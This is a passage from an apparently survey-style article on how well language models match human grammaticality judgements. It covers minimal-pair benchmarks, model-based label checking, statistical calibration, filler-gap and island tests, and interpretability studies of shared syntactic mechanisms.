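The low correlation came partly from a group of sentence pairs on which ChatGPT was consistently wrong. More than 90% of people preferred "Who the hell asked who out?" to "Who asked who the hell out?", but ChatGPT chose the second sentence more than 90% of the time. It also consistently preferred "A cuter surfer than my husband came along the beach" to "A surfer cuter than my husband came along the beach". Qiu and colleagues found no pattern in these failures. In a standard two-sided test, ChatGPT significantly preferred the wrong sentence in 10 of the 148 contrasts, compared with three for laypeople.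 A linguist who saw only ChatGPT's answers would have no reason to doubt those ten results, because ChatGPT would give the same answer if asked again.

Newer models are more accurate, but they still don't match people on individual pairs. In *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm*, Liu and Reiter (2026) gave the same pairs to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.5, again 50 times each, and compared the results with the choices of 307 people from the original study. Most of the models chose the intended sentence more often than people did. Claude's and GPT-4o's scores were mostly near 100%, while people's varied widely from item to item.

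Correlations looked quite different depending on whether the researchers averaged over grammatical categories or compared individual items. With the original prompt, they were:

| Model | Averages by category | Individual items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.63 | 0.56 |

Of the three models in the table, Llama agrees with people most by category and least by item, though the three item figures are nearly the same. The table leaves out the two older GPT models because their published correlations are identical for two of the three prompts, which suggests a copying error. Linguists rarely need to know how acceptable a category is on average, so the item column is more useful. Its figures may understate how well the models agree with people, because people's choices on individual pairs are noisy. In BLiMP's human data,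 two random halves of the raters correlated at only 0.54 in how strongly they supported each label.

Liu and Reiter also compared the spread of scores using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change needed to turn one set of scores into the other. By this measure Llama was closest to people and Claude furthest. But the measure ignores which pairs received which scores. If people scored 100% on ten pairs and 50% on ten others, and a model did the reverse, the distance would be zero.

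The models diverged most from people on quantifiers and on binding, the rules for what a pronoun can refer to. For example, "Jack asked Sally to be allowed to take care of himself" is correct, but the version with *herself* is not. Only three of the 148 contrasts concern quantifiers and seven concern binding, while 49 fit none of the categories. The models did well on agreement between subject and verb, but only one contrast tests it. Changing the prompt made little difference, for example when it asked for the judgement of a participant instead of a linguist.

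### Agreeing without finding mistakes

Collecting human judgements is the expensive part of building a test, so researchers have a strong incentive to let a model check the labels. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (November 2026), Guofang Tang and Zheng Qu tested this practice on the 348 BLiMP pairs with released human judgements. A good checker should flag the 19 pairs (5.5%) whose labels speakers don't support.

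Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna served as checkers. In one version of the task, the model chose the more natural sentence of each pair, and Tang and Qu flagged the pair if it chose the wrong one. In the other, the model rated each sentence separately from 1 to 5, and they flagged the pair if the intended sentence did not get the higher rating.

For comparison, Tang and Qu built panels from the human judges. They shuffled each pair's judges 1,000 times, took the first one, three or five as a panel, and evaluated both the panels and the models against the remaining 14 to 16.

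| Checker | Agrees with the other judges' majority | Finds unsupported labels | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% | 16% |
| Three people | 91.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Five people | 93.4% | 44% | 32% |
| Gemini, choosing | 95.3% | 9% | 36% |
| Claude, choosing | 94.0% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna, choosing | 93.7% | 17% | 21% |
| Gemini, rating | 90.1% | 39% | 19% |
| Claude, rating | 82.7% | 52% | 13% |
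| GPT-6 Luna, rating | 81.2% | 38% | 9% |

When they chose between sentences, all three models agreed with the human majority more often than a panel of five people did, but they missed at least four in five of the unsupported labels. Both results are possible because only 19 of the 348 labels were unsupported. A checker that always accepted BLiMP's labels would be right about the other 329 pairs and score 94.5% without finding any mistakes. The models scored about the same, from 93.7% to 95.3%.

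Speakers are split on most of the pairs with unsupported labels, so any one person has a roughly even chance of rejecting the label and finds about half of them. A larger panel doesn't find more, but it wrongly flags far fewer good pairs. Rating sentences separately helped the models find more unsupported labels, but it also led them to flag many good pairs. On a score that combines the last two columns of the table, no model did better than one person. Showing the models the intended label and asking whether native speakers would agree with it didn't change this.

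The BLiMP comparison is imprecise because it uses only 19 pairs. Tang and Qu had decided in advance that the best model should fall clearly below a panel of three people. It did fall below the panel, but the margin of error included zero difference. They also tested 1,693 pairs from QFrBLiMP, the Quebec French collection, each judged by 12 speakers. On these pairs, the models that chose between sentences found 38% to 46% of the 112 unsupported labels, and a single speaker found 50%.

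### What happens to the pairs a model rejects

Tang and Qu suspected that the models used to check the test made non-random mistakes, because they had been trained on much the same text as the models being tested. Random mistakes would remove some good pairs but leave the test equally hard. They used string probability to score ten open models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on the English and French pairs. They then looked only at pairs whose labels most people supported.

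The ten models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the supported pairs that Gemini had flagged in the rating task than on those it had accepted. Every model was less accurate on the flagged pairs, whichever of the seven checkers had flagged them (the six in the table and a majority vote among the three models that chose). In one French pair, 92% of speakers preferred *copinages*, roughly "cronyism", to the English loanword *plugs*. Six of the seven checkers flagged this pair, and only two of the ten models preferred the intended sentence.

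Deleting every pair that Gemini flagged raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number at random left it unchanged. In French, deleting the flagged pairs would have removed 426, of which only 85 had unsupported labels, and kept 27 whose labels speakers reject. All ten models scored higher on the French pairs filtered this way than on those left after people had removed the bad pairs. The ranking of the models barely changed, so filtering with Gemini would do little harm to comparisons between models, but it would overstate how much grammar a model has learned.

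Some of the gap arises because certain pairs are hard for both people and models. Pairs that one person wrongly flagged were 13.7 points harder for the models, and pairs that a majority of three people wrongly flagged were 21.7 points harder. The gap for Gemini's ratings was 19.5 points, no larger than for the panel of three. When the models had to choose between sentences (forced choice), the gap was 27.5 to 32.2 points, and for most models it was clearly larger than for the panel. The evidence that models share blind spots is therefore strongest for forced choice.

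Tang and Qu repeated the test on 756 Dutch pairs, after fixing the prompts, checkers and criteria in advance. Dutch speakers had rated the sentences one at a time, so Tang and Qu measured support for a pair as the chance that a random rating of the good sentence was higher than a random rating of the bad one. The pairs that Gemini wrongly flagged were 13.4 points harder, again for all ten models, and deleting the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 1.6 points more than deleting pairs at random. But only one of the seven checkers had a clearly larger gap than a single human rater. Filtering by Gemini and by people gave the same average accuracy, as on BLiMP.

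The study can't show why the checkers and the test-takers fail on the same pairs. Shared training text is a plausible explanation, but Tang and Qu didn't test it directly. They also didn't score any open model with more than 9 billion parameters, and different prompts might find more of the bad labels. An unsupported label isn't necessarily a mistake, since the judges may speak a different dialect from the linguist. Tang and Qu advise sending the pairs that a model flags to human judges instead of deleting them.

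### Contested judgements

Most of the agreement comes from sentences that everyone judges the same way, and a linguist needs a model least for those. The Quebec judges split evenly between a singular and a plural verb after *la majorité des amis de Pierre* ("most of Pierre's friends"). The test labels the plural as correct and none of the seven checkers objected, so a linguist who wanted to know whether speakers accept both would have learned nothing from the checkers.

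The BLiMP figures give a rough idea of how much a model's approval is worth. Gemini, when choosing between sentences, missed 91% of the unsupported labels and accepted about 99% of the supported ones. Suppose a linguist doubts a published contrast and thinks it has a 50% chance of failing with speakers, about the rate that Linzen and Oseki found for the contrasts they doubted. If Gemini approves the contrast, the chance that it lacks support becomes

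0.91 / (0.91 + 0.99) = 0.48.

The linguist has learned almost nothing. If Gemini rejects the contrast, the same calculation gives roughly 0.9, so a rejection is worth following up. Rejections are rare, though, and the estimate depends on a handful of flagged pairs in English.

Models also handle variation between speakers poorly. In *Almost native (?)*, Catasso had five models and 200 native speakers rate 150 German sentences. The models and speakers agreed closely on sentences that were clearly grammatical or ungrammatical. On regional and social variants, the models leaned towards the rules of standard German and gave more all-or-nothing ratings than people did. Such models are poor substitutes for dialect speakers, whose judgements linguists often lack.

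### Combining model answers with human ones

Researchers often trust a model on new sentences because it agrees with people on old ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) explain in *This human study did not involve human subjects* why this agreement isn't enough. Drawing on work by Ludwig and colleagues, they set out two conditions for replacing people with a model outright.

The test materials must not be in the model's training data, but this is hard to confirm for BLiMP and the *Linguistic Inquiry* sentences. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by listing in advance all the sentences they care about and having people judge a random sample. The model's accuracy on the sample is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if it has memorized some items.

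The other condition, that the model's errors must not distort the researcher's estimate, is harder to meet. Errors distort the estimate if they vary with whatever the researcher is comparing. Suppose a linguist wants to know whether a construction sounds worse with rare verbs. If the model underrates all sentences with rare verbs, it will show an effect that speakers may not have, however accurate it is on average. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To prove that the errors don't distort the estimate, the linguist would need the human data that the model was supposed to replace.

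They recommend statistical calibration instead, which uses a small human sample to correct a large set of model answers. One version, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average as

estimate = H − λ · (M₁ − M₂),

where H is the average human answer on the items people judged, M₁ is the model's average on those same items, and M₂ is its average on a larger set that nobody judged. The researcher sets λ, the weight given to the model, to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the model's answers carry no information about people's, λ is close to 0 and only the human data count.

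For example, suppose speakers judge 100 pairs and prefer the intended sentence 80% of the time. The model prefers it 92% of the time on those pairs and 90% on 1,000 others drawn from the same population. The model prefers the intended sentence more often than speakers do, but the correction uses only the difference between the model's two averages. With λ at 1, the estimate is 80 − (92 − 90) = 78%. The pairs that speakers judged happened to be slightly easier than the larger set, and the model's answers help to correct for this.

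The benefit of adding model answers to human judgements depends on how well the model predicts individual human answers. Even unlimited model answers can multiply the effective size of a human sample by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between model and human scores across items. At Llama's item-level correlation of 0.52, 100 judged pairs would be equivalent to about 137. At 0.92, they would be equivalent to about 650, but Llama reached that correlation only for category averages, which can't be used here. Hullman and colleagues report similarly modest gains from other fields. In one study, 100,000 model answers about moral dilemmas made 10,000 human decisions equivalent to at most 11,275.

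Calibration suits questions about many sentences, such as how often speakers share the judgements in a textbook. It helps little with a single disputed contrast, because the correction comes from human answers about the same kind of item. But a linguist may need only a few speakers to check such a contrast. Mahowald and colleagues worked out that if a linguist is already confident that one sentence type is better, and at least five speakers, using at least five different sentences of each type, all agree, a full forced-choice experiment would probably find that at least 75% of speakers share that preference. If the speakers disagree, the contrast needs a full experiment.

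## Sensitivity to sentence structure

A model's judgments can match speakers' judgments on every sentence in a test even if the model follows a rule that no speaker follows. A linguist can discover this only by testing the model on other sentences, which may be the ones the linguist cares about.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model that makes each verb agree with the nearest noun before it gets "The key is on the table" right. It also gets "The key to the cabinet is on the table" right, because *key* and *cabinet* are both singular. It fails only when the two nouns differ in number, as in "The key to the cabinets is on the table". If one test sentence in twenty is like that, the model scores 95%.

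Mismatched nouns expose this shortcut but not others. A model that made the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence would get all three sentences right, and Vázquez Martínez and colleagues showed that this rule solves every subject-verb paradigm in BLiMP. "Behind the cabinets, the key to the drawers is rusting" is a harder test because the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural. Both shortcuts give *are*, while agreement with the subject gives *is*. A model that always made the verb agree with the second noun would still pass, so the linguist needs sentences with several different structures.

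Shortcuts like these are linear rules, which refer to the order of words, whereas structural rules refer to phrases and clauses. For English questions, fronting the first auxiliary is a linear rule and fronting the main-clause auxiliary is a structural one. The two rules give different results only for sentences such as "The boy who is singing can dance", where the first auxiliary is not in the main clause. An experimenter can therefore keep questions formed from such sentences out of the training data and then test which rule a network applies to them.

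In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained recurrent networks to copy sentences and turn them into questions, using a fragment of English with a 66-word vocabulary. The training questions were made from sentences like "the newt can confuse my yak" and "the newt can confuse my yak who will sleep". These questions fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary. The networks also practised copying sentences like "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak", but saw no questions made from them in training. When a network was then tested on turning this sentence into a question, starting with "will" indicated the first rule and starting with "can" indicated the second.

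The result depended on the network's design. McCoy and colleagues tested six designs on two versions of the language, training 100 networks for each combination. Most LSTM networks fronted the first auxiliary nearly every time, as did the plain version of another type, the GRU. Two older designs showed little preference and often produced an auxiliary that wasn't in the sentence. But a GRU with attention, a mechanism that lets the network look back at earlier steps in reading the sentence, strongly favoured the main auxiliary. Futrell and Mahowald summarize the study as showing that such networks learn a linear rule, which is true of many of them but not of the GRU with attention.

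All six designs fronted the main auxiliary more often in the version of the language where auxiliaries agreed with their subjects (*does* or *do*), which gave the networks an extra clue to structure. The results also depended on the networks' random starting weights. Most LSTMs with attention did badly, but one was nearly perfect. A linguist who trains a single network therefore can't tell whether its rule comes from the design or from the starting weights.

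McCoy and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal summaries of each sentence. The classifiers could reliably identify the main auxiliary from the summaries of the LSTMs and the plain GRU, even though these networks mostly fronted the first auxiliary. The networks therefore contained the information that the structural rule needs but did not use it to form questions, so the classifiers alone would have given the wrong impression of their grammar.

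### The training objective

McCoy and colleagues had trained their networks much like translation programs. Each network read a sentence and produced another, and was scored only on the words it produced. A language model has to predict every word, including those of the original sentence. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that this difference in the training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve, matters a great deal.

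They trained small transformers from scratch under five objectives. The tasks were English and German questions, passives, changes of tense and simple subject-verb agreement. In the agreement task, the linear and structural rules both fitted the training sentences, such as "my zebra by the yak swims". The test sentences had nouns that differed in number, as in "my zebras by the yak swim", so a model would score 0% if it had learned the linear rule and 100% if it had learned the structural one.

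Only the language-modelling objective did well on all five tasks. On English questions it averaged about 75% over five training runs, and some runs reached 100%. The next-best objective also involves predicting words one at a time, but is scored only on the words of the question. It reached 60% at best on English questions, though it matched language modelling on German questions and passives. Ahuja and colleagues then trained a GRU under both objectives. It learned the structural rule for questions when it had to predict every word, but not when it had to produce only the question.

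They also switched off some of the transformers' attention heads, the components that pass information from one word to another. Partway through training, one model got 30% of the withheld questions right. It got 100% with one selection of heads switched off and 0% with another, though in the second case it still handled the familiar sentence types perfectly. Both rules were present in one network, and the linear one was still there at the end of training, when the whole model's behaviour had moved closer to the structural rule. The same procedure found neither rule in untrained networks, so the selection of heads hadn't created them.

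Ahuja and colleagues expanded the training set of 100,000 examples with 10,000 that fit only the structural rule. The model then generalized perfectly, and they found no linear rule inside it with any of the 128 search settings they tried. Real English text contains some examples that fit only the structural rule, but for a construction where these are very rare, a model may contain two competing rules and follow one or the other depending on the sentence.

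Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language modelling favours structure because the structural grammar is the simpler description of the whole text. A noun phrase such as "my zebra by the yak" can be a subject or an object, and a grammar with phrases needs to describe it only once. They compared structural and linear grammars on simplicity and fit to the data. The transformers tended to learn the structural rule where the structural grammar scored better overall, and failed to learn it in a case where the linear grammar did. If children have a similar general preference for simple descriptions, they may not need an innate ban on linear rules. However, the evidence comes from tiny artificial languages, and it shows a correlation between simplicity and what the models learn without identifying a mechanism.

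### Words that require a gap

The auxiliary in a question moves only to the front of its own clause, but a word such as *what* can belong to a position several clauses away, as in "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour last night". *What* is the filler, and its gap follows *devour*. Neither is grammatical without the other, which gives two separate predictions to test. The usual test compares four sentences, with or without the filler and with or without the gap. The surprisals here are invented for illustration.

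| Sentence | Grammatical | Measured at | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I know that the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. | yes | *the gazelle* | 7 bits |
| I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday. | no | *the gazelle* | 10 bits |
| I know that the lion devoured yesterday. | no | *yesterday* | 14 bits |
| I know what the lion devoured yesterday. | yes | *yesterday* | 6 bits |

Each additional bit of surprisal halves the probability. The words *the gazelle* are 3 bits more surprising after *what* than after *that*, and so one-eighth as probable. This should happen if the model has learned that a filler needs a gap, because the object fills the place where the gap should be. In the sentences without an object, *yesterday* is 8 bits less surprising after *what*, or 256 times more probable, as expected if the model has learned that a gap needs a filler. The verb must require an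 object, as *devour* does, because "I know that the lion ate yesterday" is grammatical without one.

The interaction, sometimes called the licensing interaction, combines the two differences:

(10 − 7) − (6 − 14) = 3 + 8 = 11 bits.

Subtracting one difference from the other removes effects unrelated to gaps. If a model's surprisal were 2 bits higher for everything after *what*, both differences would rise by 2 and the interaction would still be 11. The measurement also starts after *what*, so it excludes that word's own low probability, which may have affected the result for BLiMP's sentence about Martin and the cashier.

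The evidence at *the gazelle* is less direct than the evidence at *yesterday*, because "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle" can still become grammatical if it continues with "with". A model that shows no difference at *the gazelle* may have learned the rule but allow for a later gap. People do slow down at such points when they read, an effect psycholinguists discovered in the 1980s.

Some phrases, called islands, don't allow gaps even when a filler comes earlier. "I know what the actress bought the painting that depicted yesterday" is ungrammatical because the gap is inside the phrase that begins with *the painting*. If a model has learned this, *what* should no longer affect its predictions inside the island. An object might then have a surprisal of 9 bits with or without *what*, and *yesterday* a surprisal of 15 bits with or without it, so the interaction would be (9 − 9) − (15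 − 15) = 0.

Researchers can require that the interaction disappear in an island, or only that it be smaller than in a matching sentence without one. A drop from 11 bits to 4 would meet only the second standard. Even a drop to zero might occur because the model lost track of *what* in a long and complicated sentence, rather than because it is sensitive to islands. To rule this out, the linguist needs to show that the interaction stays large in sentences of similar length whose gap is in a permitted place, such as the one about the guide and his friend.

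### From simple gaps to parasitic ones

*What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (Wilcox, Levy and colleagues, 2018) brought the gap test into this debate by applying it to recurrent networks. *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2022) extended it to transformers, with simple models based on short word sequences as a baseline, and tested seven kinds of island. Islands were a good target because linguists had long considered them strong candidates for innate knowledge. They look arbitrary, similar ones occur in many languages, and children hear little direct evidence about them.

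In a discouraging earlier study by Chowdhury and Zamparelli, a recurrent network gave low probabilities to whole sentences that violate islands, but also fairly low probabilities to plain yes-no questions, which can't violate islands because they contain no gap. Chowdhury and Zamparelli concluded that the network had learned to penalize complexity rather than island violations. Wilcox and colleagues replied that whole-sentence probability was the wrong measure. Using word-by-word tests, they found that models had learned that fillers and gaps go together and can be far apart, and had learned many of the island constraints. They took this as evidence against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for this part of English.

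Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, accept that models do well on the simple cases but argue that the simple cases are too easy. They chose constructions in which a second gap rescues a sentence that one gap would ruin. The first is the parasitic gap:

- Bad: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon."
- Good: "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon."

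The good sentence means that the speaker knows which person will soon find it annoying to have John talk to them. The phrase "John's talking to" is the subject of its clause and so an island, and the gap inside it is acceptable only because there is another gap after *annoy*. In the second construction, across-the-board movement, a filler belongs to both halves of a phrase joined by *and*:

- Bad: "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon."
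- Good: "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon."

Lan and colleagues tested seven models. The table converts the amount of text they were trained on into years of listening. The last row shows a model from a later study by Ziv and colleagues.

| Model | Training tokens | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM and transformer trained on speech to children | 8.6 million | 10 months |
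| LSTM and transformer trained on Wikipedia | 90 million | 8 years |
| GPT-2 | 8 billion | 730 years |
| GPT-3 | 114 billion | 10,300 years |
| GPT-J | 402 billion | 36,540 years |
| LLaMA-3.2-3b | about 9 trillion | over 800,000 years |

A model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical continuation after *annoy* (*soon*) even a slightly higher probability than the ungrammatical one (*you*). On the example sentences, all seven models preferred the ungrammatical continuation. To check whether the choice of words was to blame, Lan and colleagues used templates to generate 8,064 sets of sentences with parasitic gaps and 6,624 with across-the-board movement. GPT-3 was the best model by a large margin, but it chose correctly in only 40.9% of the parasitic-gap sets and 71.6% of the across-the-board sets.

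In a direct comparison, a model might prefer *you* to *soon* even if it had learned that a gap belongs there, because "annoy you" is a common phrase and "annoy soon" is a strange one. Lan and colleagues therefore also checked the filler's effect, as Wilcox and colleagues had, by comparing each pair with a version that has *that* in place of *who*. They still found no sign that the models had approximated the two patterns.

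These failures may have occurred because the training text contains too little evidence or because the models are bad learners. To find out which, Lan and colleagues retrained one model on text to which they had added examples of both constructions, and its performance improved considerably. The model's design could therefore represent at least much of the pattern, and the original text probably had too few examples. Lan and colleagues tentatively offer this as support for the poverty argument, reasoning that children acquire these patterns from input that contains few examples. The inference depends on how efficiently the model learns, because a better learner with no grammatical bias might need fewer examples.

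Ziv and colleagues, including Lan, repeated the learning experiment with eight models covering the table's whole range, using the same lenient scoring. Their results also did not support the idea that a learner with weak grammatical biases would acquire these patterns. Their other experiment tests whether models learn attested patterns more easily than unattested ones. Children need far less text than large training sets contain, so training on that much text makes a model's failure more telling and its success less convincing.

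### Why the studies disagree

In December 2025, Lars Johnsen reported much better results in *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models*. GPT-4's ratings were perfect on two English constructions, parasitic gaps and question formation, and weaker only on across-the-board movement. Johnsen concludes that such patterns may be learnable from text alone, without innate bias.

Wilcox and colleagues disagree with Lan and colleagues more about what a model has to learn than about the data. Both groups find that models handle simple gaps and at least some islands. This weakens the poverty of the stimulus argument if the argument concerns only those patterns, but if it concerns everything adults know about gaps, including parasitic ones, a model that scores 40.9% does not weaken it. The argument's defenders usually rely on the rarer patterns, so Lan and colleagues are testing its stronger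 form.

Johnsen's study tested GPT-4 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which were larger and newer than the models Lan and colleagues tested and had further training to follow instructions. It prompted the models for ratings from 1 to 5, a method open to the usual doubts about prompting, whereas Lan and colleagues compared probabilities at one word. Since GPT-4's training text very probably included linguistics papers on parasitic gaps, the result can't settle a learnability claim, but it suggests that newer models could stand in for speakers on some English constructions.

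The test sentences differ as well. Lan and colleagues put the first gap inside a subject, as in "John's talking to". One of Johnsen's two types puts the parasitic gap in a final clause, as in "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in?" The two studies also differ on which construction is harder, since GPT-3 did better on across-the-board movement and GPT-4 did better on parasitic gaps. The choice of sentences may explain this difference as much as the constructions do.

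Some of Johnsen's items also don't test what they should. The paper's example of a wrongly fronted auxiliary is "Had the boy who is crying will go outside?" The linear rule would give "Is the boy who crying will go outside?" Johnsen's sentence adds a *had* that neither rule would produce and leaves both original auxiliaries in place, so a model could reject it without knowing which auxiliary should move. The paper also lists "Which organization did you donate money to because you believed in it?" as ungrammatical, but later says that sentences of this type should generally count as well formed, as they do for most English speakers. Finally, the paper has only 80 sets of sentences for three constructions in two languages, or about 13 for each combination, so one set more or less would change a combination's score by about eight points.

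To settle the matter, a linguist could test the newer models on the sentences from Lan and colleagues, measure the models' probabilities as well as their ratings, and collect speakers' ratings of the same sentences. Speakers may be less sure about "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon" than about the usual textbook examples. If so, a model whose results are also less clear for that sentence hasn't necessarily failed.

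### Changing the model's state

All these tests infer a model's rule from its answers. Researchers can also change part of the model's hidden state and see whether its predictions change accordingly, which provides the causal evidence that probes lack.

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used such interventions to test whether three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, handle different kinds of gap in the same way. After "I know that the man liked", a model should predict an object such as *him*. After "I know who the man liked", it should predict a full stop. The two beginnings differ in only one word, so a model that predicts both correctly must distinguish them in its hidden state.

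The method looks for a single direction **a** in the hidden state that carries the distinction. Let b be the hidden state at some word of the sentence with *that*, and s the state at the corresponding word of the sentence with *who*. The intervention replaces b with

b + (s · a − b · a) a,

where s · a and b · a measure how far each state extends along the direction. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the direction was simply the first of them. If b is (2, 5) and s is (−3, 1), the new state is (−3, 5). The first number now comes from the sentence with *who*, and everything else stays as it was. If the model then predicts a full stop after "I know that the man liked", the direction carries the filler's effect.

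Training finds the direction without changing the model. Boguraev and colleagues measured success by how much the swap shifted the odds from one ending to the other. If *him* was four times as probable as the full stop before the swap, and the full stop was five times as probable as *him* afterwards, the odds shifted by a factor of 20.

A direction that works on the sentences used to find it proves little, since the search might have found one that the model normally never uses. Testing it on other constructions is more informative. Boguraev and colleagues did this with seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked"). For example, a direction found in questions might make a model treat "It was clear that the man liked" as if a filler had come before it.

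They also included two controls. One is subject-verb agreement, which links words a similar distance apart but involves no gap. The other contrasts verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, such as "ran" in "some man ran", where a full stop follows the verb without any filler. If the directions encoded only that a full stop comes next, they would work on these sentences too.

The directions transferred far better between the gap constructions than to the controls. The difference was statistically significant at every word position in sentences with one clause, and at nearly every position in longer sentences. The models seem to use a partly shared mechanism for constructions that linguists have long grouped together on theoretical grounds. A model could have passed every behavioural test in this section without a shared mechanism, by learning each construction separately.

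The sharing was incomplete. It was stronger between sentences that both involved people (*who*) or both involved things (*what*), even when the sentences had the same construction, although the usual accounts of English give *who* and *what* the same structure. A direction found in one-clause sentences worked on the first few words of a two-clause sentence, weakened at the first verb and recovered only by the last verb, where the gap could finally appear. Since fillers can be any number of clauses away from their gaps, a fully general mechanism should have worked throughout. Boguraev and colleagues say the transfer might be incomplete because the models have a noisy version of the human rule, or because the human categories are less sharp than linguists suppose. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

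The study also found that rare constructions tended to benefit from directions identified in common ones, as if the model handled rare sentences with a mechanism it had learned from common ones. This suggests a hypothesis to test on people, that practice with questions helps children or second-language learners understand clefts more than practice with clefts helps them understand questions. However, the trend is based on only seven constructions, and two of them do not fit it. Relative clauses are the most frequent of the seven, but their directions transferred poorly. Topicalization ("The bagel, I liked") is rare but benefited less than expected. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), on how models learn gap dependencies under developmental constraints, nevertheless cites topicalization as an example of a construction that benefits.

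The study doesn't by itself support claims about learnability, because the Pythia models were trained on far more text than a child hears. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) argues that interventions could help narrow down theories of acquisition if researchers also controlled the conditions under which the models learn. Finding a shared mechanism in a model trained on only as much text as a child hears would be much stronger evidence than an intervention study or a controlled-training study alone.

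### Agreement in the same units

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for shared machinery with a different method, borrowed from neuroscience. Researchers find the brain areas that process faces by comparing brain activity when people look at faces and at other objects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared activity in seven language models on the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences of each BLiMP paradigm. For each paradigm, they kept the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the two. A unit is one of the numbers that a layer outputs, and GPT-2's largest version has 48 layers of 1,600 units, or 76,800 in all.

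The selection was consistent. When they split the 1,000 pairs of a paradigm in half and selected units separately using each half, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the paradigm, whereas two random sets would share about 1%. To test whether the selected units mattered, they set those units to zero and measured each model's accuracy on pairs not used for the selection. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for the same number of random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma to 0.8 in DeepSeek.

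Different kinds of agreement shared more units with each other than with other phenomena. BLiMP has separate sections for subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement (*this dealership*, *these dealerships*) and reflexives. The sets for paradigms in different agreement sections shared 15% to 23% of their units, while the agreement paradigms shared only 6% to 8% with the rest of BLiMP. Most other sections, such as ellipsis and quantifiers, showed little sign of corresponding to categories in the models. No unit appeared in the sets for all 67 paradigms, which is evidence against a general grammar module. Results for Russian and Chinese were similar. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

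Kryvosheieva and colleagues checked whether the units respond to any change of word, even one that breaks no rule. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar, and used these pairs to select another set of units. This set overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below the 15% to 23% overlap between kinds of agreement. Many of the units shared between kinds of agreement may therefore respond to oddness or to word choice in general.

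They also switched off the units for one paradigm at a time and never the units that the agreement paradigms share, so the evidence that the shared units drive agreement is still correlational. The shared units could also be implementing a shortcut, since the first-noun rule solves BLiMP's subject-verb paradigms. A more decisive experiment would switch off only the shared units and test the model on sentences like the one with the cabinets, the key and the drawers. If accuracy on those sentences fell for every kind of agreement, while accuracy on islands and ellipsis stayed the same, the units would be using sentence structure to compute agreement.

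## False hypotheses that models confirm

Studies of gaps and agreement usually start from a rule linguists already accept and test whether a model follows it. If it does, the researchers conclude that text is enough to learn the rule, and if it doesn't, they conclude that the model has a weakness. Neither result counts against the rule. A linguist who wants to use a model to help settle a disputed analysis needs a test that the analysis could fail, and so needs to know how often the model would support a wrong analysis.

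When Gemini chose between BLiMP sentences, its agreement with a label was little evidence that the label was correct, because its choices also matched most of the labels that speakers don't support. Similarly, a test provides little evidence for an analysis if it supports wrong analyses almost as often as correct ones.

### Five invented constructions

In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) looked for this problem in tests of constructions, which are patterns that pair a form with a meaning. One example is "a terrible five weeks", where *a* and an adjective come before a number and a plural noun, an order English normally doesn't allow. Researchers usually test whether a model can pick out the sentences that contain a real construction. Dunn and Eida instead used constructions they had made up.

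They collected 500 English sentences, 100 for each of five clause types: clauses with no object ("One little boy stands up"), with a noun phrase as object, with another clause as object, and with two objects, and passives. They judged all 100 sentences of each type to be instances of one construction. They also invented five plausible names for constructions, such as "the Reverted Focus construction". Each prompt gave GPT-4 one of the names, an example sentence and six more sentences of the same type, and asked it to pick out the three that were instances of the construction. No grammatical difference separated any three of the six sentences from the others.

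Dunn and Eida ran 100 prompts for each combination of name and clause type, with randomly chosen sentences. They checked whether GPT-4 sorted the same two sentences the same way whenever the two appeared together. If it put them in the same group in two prompts out of three, the pair scored 66%. All 25 combinations averaged between 90% and 95%. Dunn and Eida concluded that GPT-4 had hallucinated constructions, and that a linguist who had proposed one of them would have found support for it.

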